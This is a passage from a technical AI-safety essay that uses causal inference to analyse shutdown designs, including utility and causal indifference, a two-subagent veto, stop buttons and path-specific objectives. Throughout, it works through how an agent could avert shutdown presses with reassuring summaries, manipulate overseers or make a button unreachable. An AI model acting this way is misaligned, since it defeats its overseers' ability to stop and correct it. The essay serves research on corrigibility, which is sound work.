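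When the agent picks its report by coin toss, we can describe every case in which the experiment settles the counterfactuals. The shares of the four response types define a point in a tetrahedron, with a pure type at each corner. Dawid and Senn's result implies that the experiment determines these shares only if the overseers' decision under one of the two reports is certain, which is true along four of the tetrahedron's six edges. One of the other two edges mixes overseers who always press with those who never do, and the other mixes the two types whose decision depends on the report. The midpoints of these two edges are the pair of models in Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' example.

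The theorem concerns whole levels. For almost any model, some counterfactual question has an answer that experiments don't determine, but other counterfactual questions can still be answered. For example, the records and the test determine the baseline of 0.50 for the interfered days, which is a counterfactual. Bareinboim and colleagues also draw a corollary that answering questions at one level takes knowledge from that level or a higher one. This would conflict with the 0.50 if it applied to every single question. In their conclusion they put it more carefully, saying that being able to answer the questions at one level almost never guarantees being able to answer all the relevant ones above it. They add that the theorem is not a general impossibility result for causal inference, since modest assumptions about the model often make it possible to answer higher-level questions with lower-level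 data.

The theorem also does not give the size of the gap. If overseers press after 2 per cent of logs and 1 per cent of summaries, the share of reversed decisions lies between 1 and 3 per cent, and few designers would worry about the difference. The range is wide in the running example because both press rates are close to one half.

### Which counterfactuals experiments can settle

The theorem does not identify which individual questions experiments can answer, but a designer can find out using a procedure from Shpitser and Pearl. It starts from a causal diagram, which shows the direct influences between variables and where hidden common causes may exist. The procedure draws one copy of the diagram for each hypothetical world in the question, joins the copies through their shared background variables, and merges variables that must have the same value across copies. It then looks for groups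 of variables linked by hidden causes. It fails if a variable that directly influences such a group would need two different values at once.

Whether H_0 and H_1 differ is the simplest kind of question that Shpitser and Pearl's procedure cannot answer. The two decisions share the overseers' background state, and the agent's report directly influences both, but the report is the log in one world and the summary in the other. Shpitser and Pearl cite an earlier proof that, without further assumptions, no set of experiments determines the joint distribution of the two decisions in this case. They also prove that their procedure is complete, which means that whenever it fails, there are two models with the same diagram that predict the same results for every experiment but imply different answers to the question, as the monotone and independent models do.

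Removing hidden influences on the agent's choice doesn't help tell the two models apart. Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, note that some counterfactuals can't be identified even when the background variables of different observed variables are independent. An auditor who makes the agent choose by coin toss learns the overseers' press rate under each choice across all days, but not how the two decisions pair up on any one day.

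Dawid objects to counterfactuals partly because nobody can test them directly. Shpitser and Pearl reply that only an analysis in counterfactual terms can separate the questions that experiments answer from those they don't, and then identify which assumption would settle the rest. Their example is linearity, since experiments determine every counterfactual in a linear model. A yes-or-no decision is rarely linear, but a graded opinion might be. Suppose the overseers record a concern score out of 100 before they decide, and press at 60 or above. An experiment finds that the summary lowers the score by 10 points on average compared with the log. If it lowers every score by exactly 10, then a day that scored 55 with the summary would have scored 65 with the log and led to a press, while a day that scored 45 would have scored 55 and not led to one. The auditor then has a definite answer for each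 day. However, the experiment measures only the average drop, and "every score by exactly 10" is an assumption about pairs of scores that nobody can observe together.

### Monotonicity, and overseers who distrust good news

Monotonicity is a weaker assumption than linearity. It assumes that no overseer presses only if interfered with, so q must be 0.40. The single-day probability is then 0.167 and the reversed share is 0.10. The reversed share now equals the difference between the two press rates, so a reversal penalty penalizes the agent as much as a rate penalty, and experiments can measure both.

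Monotonicity is a strong assumption to make about people. It requires that no overseer, on any day, would press after the summary but not after the log, and clumsy reassurance can easily have that effect. An engineer who is used to seeing four or five minor failures a day wouldn't be troubled by a log with five, but a summary with none might convince her that the agent is hiding something. Or the summary might say that the backup system gives no cause for concern, when nobody had thought of worrying about it. The assumption is more plausible if the overseers have no other source of information and respond only to how many failures they read about.

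Experiments can refute monotonicity but cannot confirm it. If presses become more frequent after the summary in any group the auditor could pick out beforehand, the summary must have provoked some of them. If presses become less frequent in every such group, the summary may still have provoked some while averting more. The overseers' own explanations are weak evidence either way, because people have limited insight into their choices.

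*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* describes two ways in which researchers justify causal assumptions. Some appeal to expert knowledge, and others argue that an assumption excludes only a negligible part of all possible models. The second argument fails for monotonicity, which requires the share of one type to be exactly zero. The models that meet this requirement form a single face of the tetrahedron. A face has no volume, so monotonicity excludes nearly all models and has to be justified by knowledge of these particular overseers.

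Wrongly assuming monotonicity always makes the agent's interference look rarer than it was, because the monotone model gives the lowest single-day probability and the lowest share of reversed decisions of all the models that fit the running example. A designer who believes that provoked presses are rare but possible can build that limit into the model. If the summary provokes a press on at most 5 per cent of the interfered days, q is at least 0.35. The single-day probability then lies between 0.167 and 0.25, and the reversed share between 0.10 and 0.20. These ranges are much narrower than the full ones, and the designer has to defend only a claim about how often suspicion occurs.

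### Recording more about the overseers

Better records can narrow the range without any assumption about suspicion. Suppose the overseers' answers to the morning questionnaire divide the 200 interfered days into 100 on which they were worried and 100 on which they were calm. The auditor works out the baseline separately for each mood, by the same subtraction as before, and finds these rates:

| Morning answer | Press rate after the log | Press rate after the summary | Share of decisions reversed | Probability of a press after the log, given the summary and no press |
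|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.60 to 1.00 |
| Calm | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.053 to 0.105 |
| All interfered days | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.25 | 0.167 to 0.292 |

The overall press rates have not changed, but the maximum reversed share has fallen from 0.90 to 0.25. In every 100 worried days, the overseers would press on 90 after reading the log and pressed on 75 after reading the summary. Together these exceed 100 by 65, so the overseers would press after either report on at least 65 of those days. On the calm days, presses after either report are too rare to produce many reversals.

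The summary averted a press on between 15 and 25 of the worried days and between 5 and 10 of the calm ones. Together these make up 20 to 35 of the 120 days without a press, so the probability that the summary averted a press on a randomly chosen day without one is between 0.167 and 0.292.

These records rule out the independent model. In that model, the overseers would press after either report on only 40 of the 200 days, but the worried days alone must include at least 65 such days. So an experiment that records the overseers' mood can tell the two original models apart. But the monotone model and a new model, in which the two decisions are independent within each mood, both fit all the data the auditor now has. The new model gives a reversed share of 0.22 and a single-day probability of 0.267, while the monotone model still gives 0.10 and 0.167.

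The average also does not show the large difference between the moods. For overseers who read the summary and did not press, the probability that they would have pressed after reading the log is at least 0.60 if they were worried that morning and at most about 0.105 if they were calm. The earlier range of 0.167 to 0.833 was correct when the auditor knew only the report and the decision, but the probability can fall outside that range when the auditor knows more.

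A recorded fact helps more the more predictable it makes the decisions. In any group of similar days, the range for the reversed share is twice the smallest of four rates: pressing and not pressing after each report. Among the worried days, the smallest is the 0.10 rate of not pressing after the log, so the range is 0.20 wide. Recording the weather would leave the rates at 0.50 and 0.40 in every group, so the range would be as wide as before. The fact must also date from before the report, as the questionnaire does. Each further division leaves fewer days in each group, so sampling error grows as the range shrinks.

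The lower limits did not move in this example because the summary made presses less frequent in both moods. They rise if a recorded fact separates overseers whom the summary calms from those whom it alarms. If the rate fell from 0.90 to 0.60 among the worried and rose from 0.10 to 0.20 among the calm, the overall rates would still be 0.50 and 0.40, but at least 0.20 of all decisions would be reversals, and monotonicity would be false. Maringgele describes a hypothetical school programme that has an average effect of about zero but, according to the bounds, helped between 12 and 23 per cent of pupils. Equal averages alone would give a lower limit of zero, so the 12 per cent must come from additional information of this sort.

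If recorded facts completely determine both decisions, the range narrows to a single value. Suppose the overseers follow a written rule that they press whenever a report lists more than three failures. On one day the log would have listed five failures, but the summary they read listed two. The auditor can infer the baseline from the rule: the overseers would have pressed if they had read the log, so the summary averted a press. This inference requires that the overseers always follow the rule. If they depart from it on one day in twenty, whichever report they have read, then the two reports could lead to opposite decisions on anywhere from 0.90 to 1 of days like this one.

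## Shutdown designs that fix the button by intervention

A designer who doesn't want to assume how the overseers' two decisions are related can try to build an agent that doesn't need that assumption. Several proposals for the shutdown problem do this by having the agent plan as though the button will go down, or stay up, whatever anyone does. In Pearl's terms, almost all of the questions these designs involve are interventional, although people who write about the designs usually call them counterfactual. The questions concern what happens when something sets the button, and they use no evidence that would have been different if the button had been set.

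The agent's conduct affects whether the overseers want to press the shutdown button. Wanting to leads them to press it (H = 1), which pushes the button down (B), and the agent stops. Normally B happens exactly when H = 1, but some designs separate the two. An interference penalty measures the first part of this causal chain, from conduct to press. The designs below intervene at different points along the chain, and what each one misses depends on where it intervenes.

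### From compensation to a three-sided die

The oldest of these designs is utility indifference, which Carey and Everitt describe as a compensatory reward for a shutdown request, set so that the agent gains nothing by seeking or avoiding one. Let R_run be the agent's utility from continuing its task and R_stop a utility that rewards shutting down. The compensation is the expected R_run if the button stays up minus the expected R_stop if it goes down. In the earlier deception example, where shutting down is otherwise worth nothing, the compensation makes a press worth as much as continuing, which is 10 after the default action and 9 after the deceptive one. The agent now prefers the default action however much deception would reduce the chance of a press.

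The expected R_run "if the button stays up" is an observational quantity, so an agent can raise it without achieving anything. Suppose a project yields 10 or 0 with equal probability, and the agent builds a device that presses the button whenever the project fails. The button then stays up only after successes, so the expected yield given an unpressed button rises from 5 to 10. If an intervention holds the button up, the expected yield is 5 with or without the device, because the button stays up after failures too. Carey and Everitt add that an agent with utility indifference doesn't prepare for a shutdown request and may build subagents that won't shut down.

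They credit the improved version, causal indifference, to Jessica Taylor. Her 2016 design uses a three-sided die, X, which shows a with a very small probability ε, b with the same probability, and otherwise a blank side. If it shows a, a hidden mechanism stops the button from going down. If it shows b, the mechanism pushes the button down. If it shows the blank side, the button goes down only if someone presses it. The agent can see the button but not the die. Its utility is

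R = q × [X=a] × R_run + (1 − q) × [X=b] × R_stop

where each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not, and q is a weight between 0 and 1. The die does not depend on anything else, so the cases in which it shows a are a fair sample of what happens when something holds the button up. The expected utility is therefore

ε × ( q × E[R_run | do(not B)] + (1 − q) × E[R_stop | do(B)] )

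The factor ε multiplies the whole objective, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The die amounts to a randomised experiment on the button that an engineer could build, so the objective is at the second level of Pearl's hierarchy.

Until it is time for the button to be pressed, the agent maximises the weighted average of the two expectations. It gathers resources that would be useful either way and puts off important decisions until it can see the button. Then it pursues R_run if the button is up and R_stop if it is down. The agent gets utility only when the die shows a or b, and in those cases force on the button has no effect. It therefore has no reason to push the button or to keep anyone away from it. In the earlier example, with q at one half, the default action is worth 5 and the deceptive one 4.5, regardless of the two probabilities of a press.

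Setting q close to 1 gives a variant of utility indifference. Setting the weights to the actual probabilities of the button staying up and going down instead gives a causal version of a method that *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* credits to Chris Olah. That post illustrates the method with a game in which the agent has four possible actions: shut down at once, press the button and then shut down, make ten paperclips (after which its overseers press the button), or destroy the button and make nine paperclips. With the button up, the agent scores one point per paperclip. With the button down, the agent scores 10 for shutting down at once, 5 for pressing the button itself, and 0 for the other two actions.

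The agent treats the button's state as independent of its choice, and its only stable policy is to shut down half the time and make ten paperclips the other half. It then expects to score 5 from either action, because it thinks a press is as likely as not. But the overseers press the button exactly when the agent makes paperclips, so it always scores 0. Destroying the button would have scored 9. The method keeps the agent from destroying the button, but gives it a false belief about when its overseers press.

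### Bad bets and preventing resistance

Taylor found two problems with causal indifference. One is that the agent plans as though the button's state were unrelated to whether the overseers mean to press it, so it will accept bets that make sense only if the two are unrelated. Suppose the overseers have announced that they will press the button this afternoon. Another agent offers to give ours 3 units if the button stays up and take 2 if it goes down. With q at one half, and units that count equally towards R_run and R_stop, our agent values the bet at 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 and accepts, although it will almost certainly lose 2 units.

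The other problem is more serious for anyone worried about manipulation. If the overseers press the button and it does not go down, they will try to stop the agent some other way (Taylor's example is bombs). That would reduce R_run, which the agent cares about precisely in the cases where the button cannot go down. So the agent has a reason to prevent this, for instance by psychologically manipulating the overseers.

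The daily-report agent shows how this brings interference back. In the first example, the overseers press the button after 40 per cent of plain logs and 20 per cent of summaries. Suppose a day's work is worth 10 to the agent, but overseers who find that the button doesn't work cut the power, which reduces this to 0. With the button held up, the log is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the summary 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the choice of report makes no difference to R_stop, the agent sends the summary. It gains from the summary's effect on what the overseers want, even though it gains nothing from the summary's effect on the button.

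Both problems arise because the intervention cuts the link between the button and the overseers' intentions. It removes the arrow from the press to the button and leaves every other arrow in place, so the report still affects what the overseers want, and what they want still affects what they do next. Normally, an unpressed button is evidence that the overseers were content, but it is no evidence about them when an intervention has set it. The agent therefore prepares for cases where the overseers are alarmed and the button doesn't work, which almost never happen. One could ask the overseers not to use other means if the button fails, but Taylor considers this brittle and unrealistic. She suspected that a better form of indifference would avoid causal interventions on the button, but was unsure whether one exists.

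Even if an agent that is indifferent to the button doesn't resist shutdown, it need not care what the overseers decide. *Stop buttons and causal graphs*, a post whose author arrived at the same design independently, notes that such an agent makes no serious effort to press its button but won't avoid standing on it if someone leaves it on the floor. Carey and Everitt construct a case in which the causally indifferent agent manipulates its overseer because doing so earns it a little extra on its ordinary task. The manipulation sometimes makes him fail to request shutdown when he would want it. His expected result is −1/4, worse than if the agent had shut down.

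### Two subagents with a veto

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, split the agent into two subagents instead of averaging. One maximises expected R_run given do(not B) and its observations, and the other maximises expected R_stop given do(B) and its observations. The agent acts twice, once before the button's state is settled and once after. Either subagent can veto any action, in which case the agent takes a default action. The subagents can negotiate and make binding contracts.

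The running subagent acts as though the button is certain to stay up, and the stopping subagent as though it is certain to go down. Each therefore agrees to give the other full control in the case it considers impossible. Once the button's state is known, the subagent that was right takes over. Before then, the agent can do only what both subagents expect to be at least as good as the default. For example, it would not build a successor that resists shutdown, because the stopping subagent would veto the plan. Wentworth and Lorell also claim that the agent won't manipulate the button, because neither subagent treats its actions as a cause of the button's state. They call this their least certain claim, because bets with outside agents might create a reason to manipulate the button.

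The bets raise Taylor's first problem again, as a commenter immediately pointed out. The reply suggests adding a third subagent that doesn't care what the agent does and only tries to make money in the agent's internal betting market, using an unaltered model of the world. Its bets would correct the agent's probabilities, but the reply leaves open whether they would also give the agent a reason to influence the button.

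Another commenter asked whether the agent could arrange for the button to go down whenever its plans failed, so that an unpressed button would always mean success. The reply was that this plan works only for an agent that conditions on the button's state. Under the do-operator, neither subagent's model includes any mechanism that could affect the button. One critic calculated that both subagents would gain from a plan to control the button, but later agreed that he had used ordinary conditional probabilities.

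The veto may also prevent useful work. Suppose that, without a shutdown, investing gives the agent a reward of −1 now and 10 in every later period, while the default gives 0 throughout. The stopping subagent expects a shutdown before any of the returns arrive. If R_stop uses these rewards, the subagent compares −1 with 0 and vetoes the investment. R_stop can value outcomes differently from R_run, but then the design depends heavily on a function that nobody has written. If the default is to do nothing, R_stop must also rank some other action above doing nothing, or the stopping subagent will veto everything.

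One commenter objected that the agent would copy itself without the part that carries the button's signal, since each subagent is sure which signal will arrive. The reply is that both subagents want an accurate reading, because each expects the truth to favour it and could only lose from an error. But this also gives them a reason to keep people away from the button. Another commenter pointed out that humans could cut the wires or block the camera's view of the button, so both subagents would like the button in a vault, surrounded by sensors. Neither expects any human to press it, so neither loses anything by making it unreachable. The proposal is not designed to make the agent preserve the button or the people who use it. Wentworth and Lorell write that the agent would not particularly care if its actions killed the operators as a side effect.

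### Intervening on the wish to press

*Stop button*, a post subtitled "towards a causal solution", moves the intervention back to the overseers' wish. The agent's utility has two parts. The first rewards the button going down and the agent stopping, evaluated as if a human tries to press the button. The second is the agent's ordinary objective, evaluated as if no human tries to press it. Everything after the wish still works as usual, so the agent needs to preserve the causal path from wish to shutdown. If it destroyed the button, people who wanted to stop it would fail, and the first part would be low.

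The change removes the reason for locking the button in a vault and also deals with Taylor's resistance problem. The agent pursues its ordinary objective only when nobody wants to stop it, and when people do want to stop it, a working button earns the reward. The post lists some side effects. The agent would watch people closely for any sign that they want to stop it, because it uses its observations of them to determine which part of its utility applies. It would also have no reason to connect machines it had built to the button.

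To train such an agent, the post proposes simulating scenarios with a model of the physical world joined to a model of people. The designer swaps in people who want to press the button in some runs and people who don't in others. This is again a randomised experiment, but a simulated one, and its results are only as good as the model of people. In a real experiment, one could tell overseers to press the button on randomly chosen days, but following an instruction is not the same as wanting the agent to stop.

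A critic asked how the agent would treat a human wish to shut it down if the agent had caused that wish. In the critic's example, the agent expects to do poorly on Monday and considers frightening the humans into pressing the button so that it collects the reward for stopping. It decides against this because its utility refers only to wishes imposed by intervention. On Tuesday its plans involve killing everyone, and the humans who see this want to stop it. The critic argued that, by Monday's reasoning, this wish doesn't count either because the agent's plans caused it, so the agent can lock the doors to keep the humans from the button.

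The author replied that the training imposes the wish to press at many points in the simulated runs, including after the agent has done something alarming. A policy of locking the doors would do badly in those runs, and the agent cannot tell whether a wish is imposed. Imposing the wish on people who already want to press changes nothing, by the consistency rule used earlier to recover the baseline of 0.50. The agent would therefore treat Tuesday's humans like people with an imposed wish.

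The critic was not satisfied, because people's wish to shut the agent down never depends on what the agent does in training, while real wishes do. A capable agent might frighten people to see whether their wish changed. If they stayed calm, it would learn that something was holding their wish fixed. If they reacted normally, it would conclude that it was no longer in training, and its good behaviour in training would not predict what it did next. After a long exchange, the critic restated the idea in a form he found useful. In this version, the agent is certain that a random process it cannot influence determines how much people want to shut it down over time. It pursues shutdown if the wish ever passes a threshold and its ordinary objective otherwise. An agent with this belief sees no benefit in deceiving people about the button.

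But the belief is false, and the critic noted that anyone could win money from the agent by betting that people will want to shut it down once it starts acting frighteningly. The author gave a worse example, in which the agent is offered $100,000 if it does something very unsafe and is not shut down. The agent would accept, because it would not expect the unsafe act to make a shutdown more likely. This is like Taylor's bad bet, except that the agent ignores the link from its own conduct to the overseers' intentions instead of the link from their intentions to the button.

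An overseer's wish to press the button is valuable mainly because it responds to what the agent does. An imposed wish carries no information about the agent's behavior. The post acknowledges that its agent never reasons that people would want to stop it if it did some particular thing, so the prospect of a press gives it no reason to behave better. Making the imposed wishes resemble real ones would restore the link to the agent's behavior, but also the agent's incentive to manipulate people through that link. A follow-up, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, calls this a "non-solution" unless something else prevents the manipulation.

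### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt specify what a controllable agent must achieve, rather than altering what it believes about the button. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it is obedient, ensures that its overseer is vigilant, and is cautious. They write H = 0 for a request to shut down, the reverse of the convention here, so their do(H=0) appears below as do(H=1). Let V be the value of the outcome to the overseers, with 0 as neutral, and let I be everything they know when they decide.

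Obedience means that the agent shuts down whenever the overseers request it, even in situations where they would never have done so. Formally, P(shutdown | do(H=1)) = 1. This requirement is interventional, so a tester can check it by pressing the button at random times. A weaker, observational version requires only that the agent shut down when the overseers actually request it, which an agent could satisfy by preventing any request.

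Vigilance requires the overseers to press the button whenever E[V | I] is lower than E[V | do(shutdown), I], that is, whenever stopping the agent is better on average, given what they know, than letting it proceed. The second expectation combines an intervention with evidence, but it is still interventional because I, like the morning questionnaire, predates the intervention. The agent's earlier conduct may well have shaped I, for instance if it sent a summary instead of a log, but the comparison keeps that conduct fixed and varies only whether the agent is stopped now.

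Caution is also an interventional condition, requiring E[V | do(shutdown)] to be at least 0. Without this condition, an agent could make itself so indispensable that even vigilant overseers would never stop it. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three conditions has an expected value of at least 0 for the overseers.

They also claim that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot use threats or deception, or withhold information, to avoid shutdown. On their definition this is too strong. Suppose the agent develops a fault on 10 days in every 100. Letting it run is worth −5 to the overseers on a faulty day and 1 on a sound day, and shutting it down is worth 0. If the overseers read the plain log, they can see the faults, so they press the button on the 10 faulty days and gain 90. Now suppose the agent instead sends the same reassuring summary every day. The overseers cannot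 tell the days apart, and letting the agent run is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average, which is better than stopping it. They can therefore be perfectly vigilant and never press the button. The summary has averted 10 presses and reduced their gain from 90 to 40, yet an otherwise obedient agent would still be shutdown instructable.

Vigilance limits how much an agent can hide. If faults occurred on 20 days in 100, carrying on after the summary would be worth −0.2 on average, and vigilant overseers would have to press every day. An agent can withhold information only while the overseers are still better off, on average, letting it run than stopping it. Vigilance protects them from a net loss, but the agent can still prevent presses they would have made if they had known more.

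One of Carey and Everitt's results does compare worlds. They consider changes in the overseers' values and behavior, and ask whether the agent would still serve them at least as well as shutting down would. An agent passes this test for every change that preserves vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if the overseers remain vigilant in every case where they were vigilant before, with the same background variables. This condition is counterfactual, but if the agent ensures vigilance in every case, it only requires the overseers to be vigilant in every case after the change, which is an interventional condition. Cases therefore need to be matched across the two worlds only for an agent that sometimes lets vigilance lapse.

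The conditions are harder to use than to classify, because an agent that optimises subject to all three needs to know V. Carey and Everitt concede that if designers had V, they could build an agent that maximises it. They suggest approximating the conditions, for example by having AI advisers debate a plan's merits (for vigilance) and by penalising large or irreversible effects (for caution).

### The log and the summary under each design

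These designs don't depend on how the overseers would have acted, so a designer doesn't have to choose between the monotone and independent models. Parts of the designs can also be tested directly, since an engineer can force a button down far more easily than an auditor can establish what an overseer would have done on a particular occasion.

The price is that the agent can change the overseers' decisions without any of the designs registering it. The table shows how each would treat the summary that cuts the press rate from 0.4 to 0.2:

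| Design | What it sets | Effect of the summary that it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Causal indifference | The button | Fewer overseers want to press, and the agent may even gain from this if it prevents resistance |
| Two subagents | The button, once each way | Fewer overseers want to press, and neither subagent has a reason to object |
| *Stop button* | The wish to press | Overseers can still press, but the summary has removed their reason to |
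| Shutdown instructability | The request and the shutdown | Overseers miss presses they would have made with better information, as long as letting the agent run is still better on average |

The first three designs give up more than is necessary to stay at the second level. A rate penalty is also interventional, and it would reflect the fall from 0.4 to 0.2. The designs miss this fall because they intervene on the button or the wish, or treat the agent as having no influence on either, instead of measuring how the agent's report affects the overseers' decision.

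## Path-specific objectives and the experiments that could measure them

The designs in the previous section set the button, the wish to press or the shutdown itself, but leave the agent free to change its overseers' minds. A designer can instead leave all three alone and stop rewarding the agent for its effect on the overseers. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) does this with a score that counts an action's effect on the outcome along some causal paths and ignores its effect along others. In a shutdown case, the designer scores the agent as if its report had reached the rest of the system but the overseers' state of mind were what it would have been after the default report.

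Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for what they call delicate parts of the environment, where rewards are hard to specify and deliberate influence can easily do harm. One of their examples is a person's political beliefs, and an overseer's state of mind also qualifies. We want overseers to worry when they have reason to, so it would be a mistake to reward the agent either for their calm or for their worry.

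### One report for the work, another for the overseers

Let M be 1 if the overseers are worried after reading the day's report and 0 if they are calm, and suppose they press the button exactly when they are worried. As in the first example, they press it on 40 per cent of days after the plain log and on 20 per cent after the summary. Let Y be the value of the day's work, which is 0 if the overseers stop the agent. If they don't, Y is 10 when the agent sends the log and 9 when it sends the summary, because playing down the failures takes extra time.

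An agent that maximises the expected value of Y sends the summary, which yields 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, against 0.6 × 10 = 6 for the log. The path-specific score for the summary is the expected value of

Y_{1, M_0}

where the 1 means that the work proceeds as it does when the agent sends the summary, and M_0 is the overseers' state of mind after the log. To compute it for a particular day, the designer fixes the background variables and runs the model twice. The first run sets A to 0 and records M_0. The second sets A to 1 but feeds M_0 into every function that depends on the overseers' state of mind. The overseers are then calm on only 60 per cent of days, so the summary scores 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. The log still scores 6, and the agent sends the log. (If the agent will act again later, the designer also has to fill in the policy that it expects to follow.)

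An expression like Y_{1, M_0} is a nested counterfactual, because one potential outcome appears inside another. No single setting of A produces it. If the agent sends the summary, the overseers' state of mind is M_1 instead of M_0. If it sends the log, their state of mind is M_0, but the work doesn't proceed as it would after the summary. Keeping the overseers calm by some other means isn't enough either, because M_0 varies from day to day and the score depends on which days it is 0.

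Correa, Lee and Bareinboim (2021), in *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments*, prove a theorem that removes the nesting:

P(Y_{1, M_0} = y) = Σ_m P(Y_{1, m} = y, M_0 = m)

The probability on the right is a joint probability of Y_{1, m}, the value of the work when the agent sends the summary and the overseers' state of mind is set to m, and M_0, their state of mind when the agent sends the log. If no hidden factor affects both the overseers and the work, the two are independent. The joint probability is then P(Y_{1, m} = y) times P(M_0 = m), and separate experiments can measure each of these. Farquhar and colleagues build this independence into their models by giving every variable its own background variable.

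A hidden factor can make the product of the two experimental averages badly wrong. Suppose that 40 per cent of days are hard, that the log worries the overseers on exactly those days, and that nobody records which days are hard. After the summary, an uninterrupted day is worth 3 if hard and 13 if easy, which still averages 9. If the overseers' minds are as they would be after the log, the agent works only on the easy days, so the true score is 0.6 × 13 = 7.8. Multiplying the two averages still gives 0.6 × 9 = 5.4.

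### The recanting witness

Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments cannot generally identify a path-specific score once its effects extend beyond a single time step, even if there are no hidden common causes. They rely on a condition from *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005).

Suppose that maintenance software also reads the agent's report and orders repairs overnight. Let S be the condition of the machinery the next morning. It affects that day's work, and the overseers can see it when they arrive, so it also affects their state of mind. The designer wants to keep the report's effect on the work through the machinery but ignore every effect that passes through the overseers' minds:

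| Arrow | Influence | What passes along it in the score |
|---|---|---|
| A → S | Report on machinery | The summary |
| S → Y | Machinery on the day's work | The machinery as it is after the summary |
| A → M | Report on overseers | The log |
| S → M | Machinery on overseers | The machinery as it would be after the log |
| M → Y | Overseers on the work, through the button | Their state of mind as it would be after the log |

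The score uses two versions of S on the same morning. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, because its value reflects one action along one path and a different action along another. Experiments can't identify the effect of A on Y along the kept paths if there is a variable W, other than A, with a kept path from A to W, a kept path from W to Y and an ignored path from W to Y. They can identify it if there is no such variable and there are no hidden common causes.

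Suppose the machinery fails on half of all nights whichever report the agent sends, and the overseers are worried exactly when they see that it has failed. The day's work is worth 10 if the machinery is running and nobody stops the agent, and 0 otherwise. If the machinery would fail on the same nights after either report, the summary's score is 5. If a night that ends in failure after one report would always end well after the other, the score is 0, because on every morning when the machinery runs, the overseers would have been worried after the other report. The software acts on only one report each night, so no experiment can show which case is true. The overseers' two decisions, H_0 and H_1, present the same problem. Avin and colleagues base their condition on the earlier proof that Shpitser and Pearl cite.

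Avin and colleagues' main example concerns AZT, a drug for AIDS patients that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. Experiments cannot show how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics only as they would have without AZT, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics. Experiments can answer the same question about painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers. A designer could likewise make the score identifiable by keeping the overseers from seeing the machinery, but the overseers would then lose a source of information that doesn't depend on what the agent tells them.

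### Substitutes for the overseers' state of mind

Since the exact value of M_0 is usually out of reach, Farquhar and colleagues propose three ways to approximate it:

| Substitute | How the designer sets the overseers' state of mind | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Simulates how it would develop if the agent followed a trusted default policy | The simulation reproduces the whole system well enough |
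| State baseline | Applies a rule for how it develops from its present state | The designer knows how it tends to change naturally |
| Fixed state | Keeps it as it is now | The designer can record it, and it would change little |

All three remove the agent's incentive to influence the overseers even if the estimate is wrong, as long as the substituted value does not depend on anything the agent's action affects. If the designer wrongly assumes that the log worries the overseers on 10 per cent of days, the log scores 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the summary 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the agent still sends the log. An interference penalty is far more sensitive to such errors, because the penalty is the distance from the baseline.

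A wrong estimate does affect how the agent plans. If the designer sets the overseers' assumed state of mind to that of a calm morning, the agent plans as though nobody will press the button, however bad the news in its log. It may start jobs that would cause problems if interrupted. This is the same kind of mistake as in the paperclip game of the previous section. Farquhar and colleagues describe the method used there as a special case of their own that mostly covers single decisions.

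The policy baseline also turns the counterfactual into an interventional quantity. Farquhar and colleagues draw the substitute from the distribution that the default policy would produce given the present state, rather than reconstructing what the overseers would have thought under that night's background conditions. In the machinery example, an independent draw gives a score of 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5, halfway between the two extremes. In a simulation, the designer can rerun the same night with the same random numbers and calculate the path-specific effect exactly, but the result describes the simulated overseers.

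### Influence without an incentive

Suppose writing the summary saves an hour, so that an uninterrupted day is worth 11 after the summary and 10 after the log. The path-specific scores are then 0.6 × 11 = 6.6 for the summary and 0.6 × 10 = 6 for the log, so the agent sends the summary. It does so to save the hour, but the share of days on which the overseers press still falls from 40 to 20 per cent.

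Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a policy with no incentive to influence a delicate part of the environment may still affect it systematically as a side effect. Their method is safe only if that part is what they call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives fumbling and even use as a mallet. They suggest that people's political beliefs might be stable, because most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them in many directions. Overseers who learn about the agent only from its own reports don't have this protection.

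Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues show both what the method achieves and its limits. In one, an agent can walk a long way round for a reward of 1, or push a person into a river and take a short path for a reward of 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person, while a path-specific agent takes the long way. But if the path-specific agent acts at random one step in ten and accidentally knocks the person into the river, it then takes the short path. The researchers consider this flexibility desirable in many cases. For a shutdown agent, it means that once the overseers have been reassured, even by accident, the agent treats their calm as part of the situation when making its next decision.

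The other experiment uses a simulated recommender system whose users become more interested in whatever topics it shows them. All three substitutes slowed the drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary training, without meaningfully reducing accuracy. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Preferences drifted even when the system picked articles at random. More accurate recommendations caused faster drift, because an accurate system shows each user the same topics more often.

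This last effect doesn't depend on chance. Farquhar and colleagues credit Armstrong and Gorman (2021) with observing that an agent may systematically influence something it has no incentive to influence, if that thing carries information about what the agent is rewarded for. If reports that leave out failures are the quickest to write, an agent rewarded only for speed will reassure its overseers as reliably as one rewarded for reassuring them.

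A designer can add a penalty for the influence that remains. In the example, the summary gains the agent 0.6 and lowers the press rate by 0.2, so a penalty of more than 3 per unit of press rate is enough to make it send the log. An ordinary agent would gain 8.8 − 6 = 2.8 from the summary, so the penalty would have to exceed 14. The penalty can be smaller under the path-specific score because that score already removes most of the incentive to send the summary.

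### Recording what the agent was about to do

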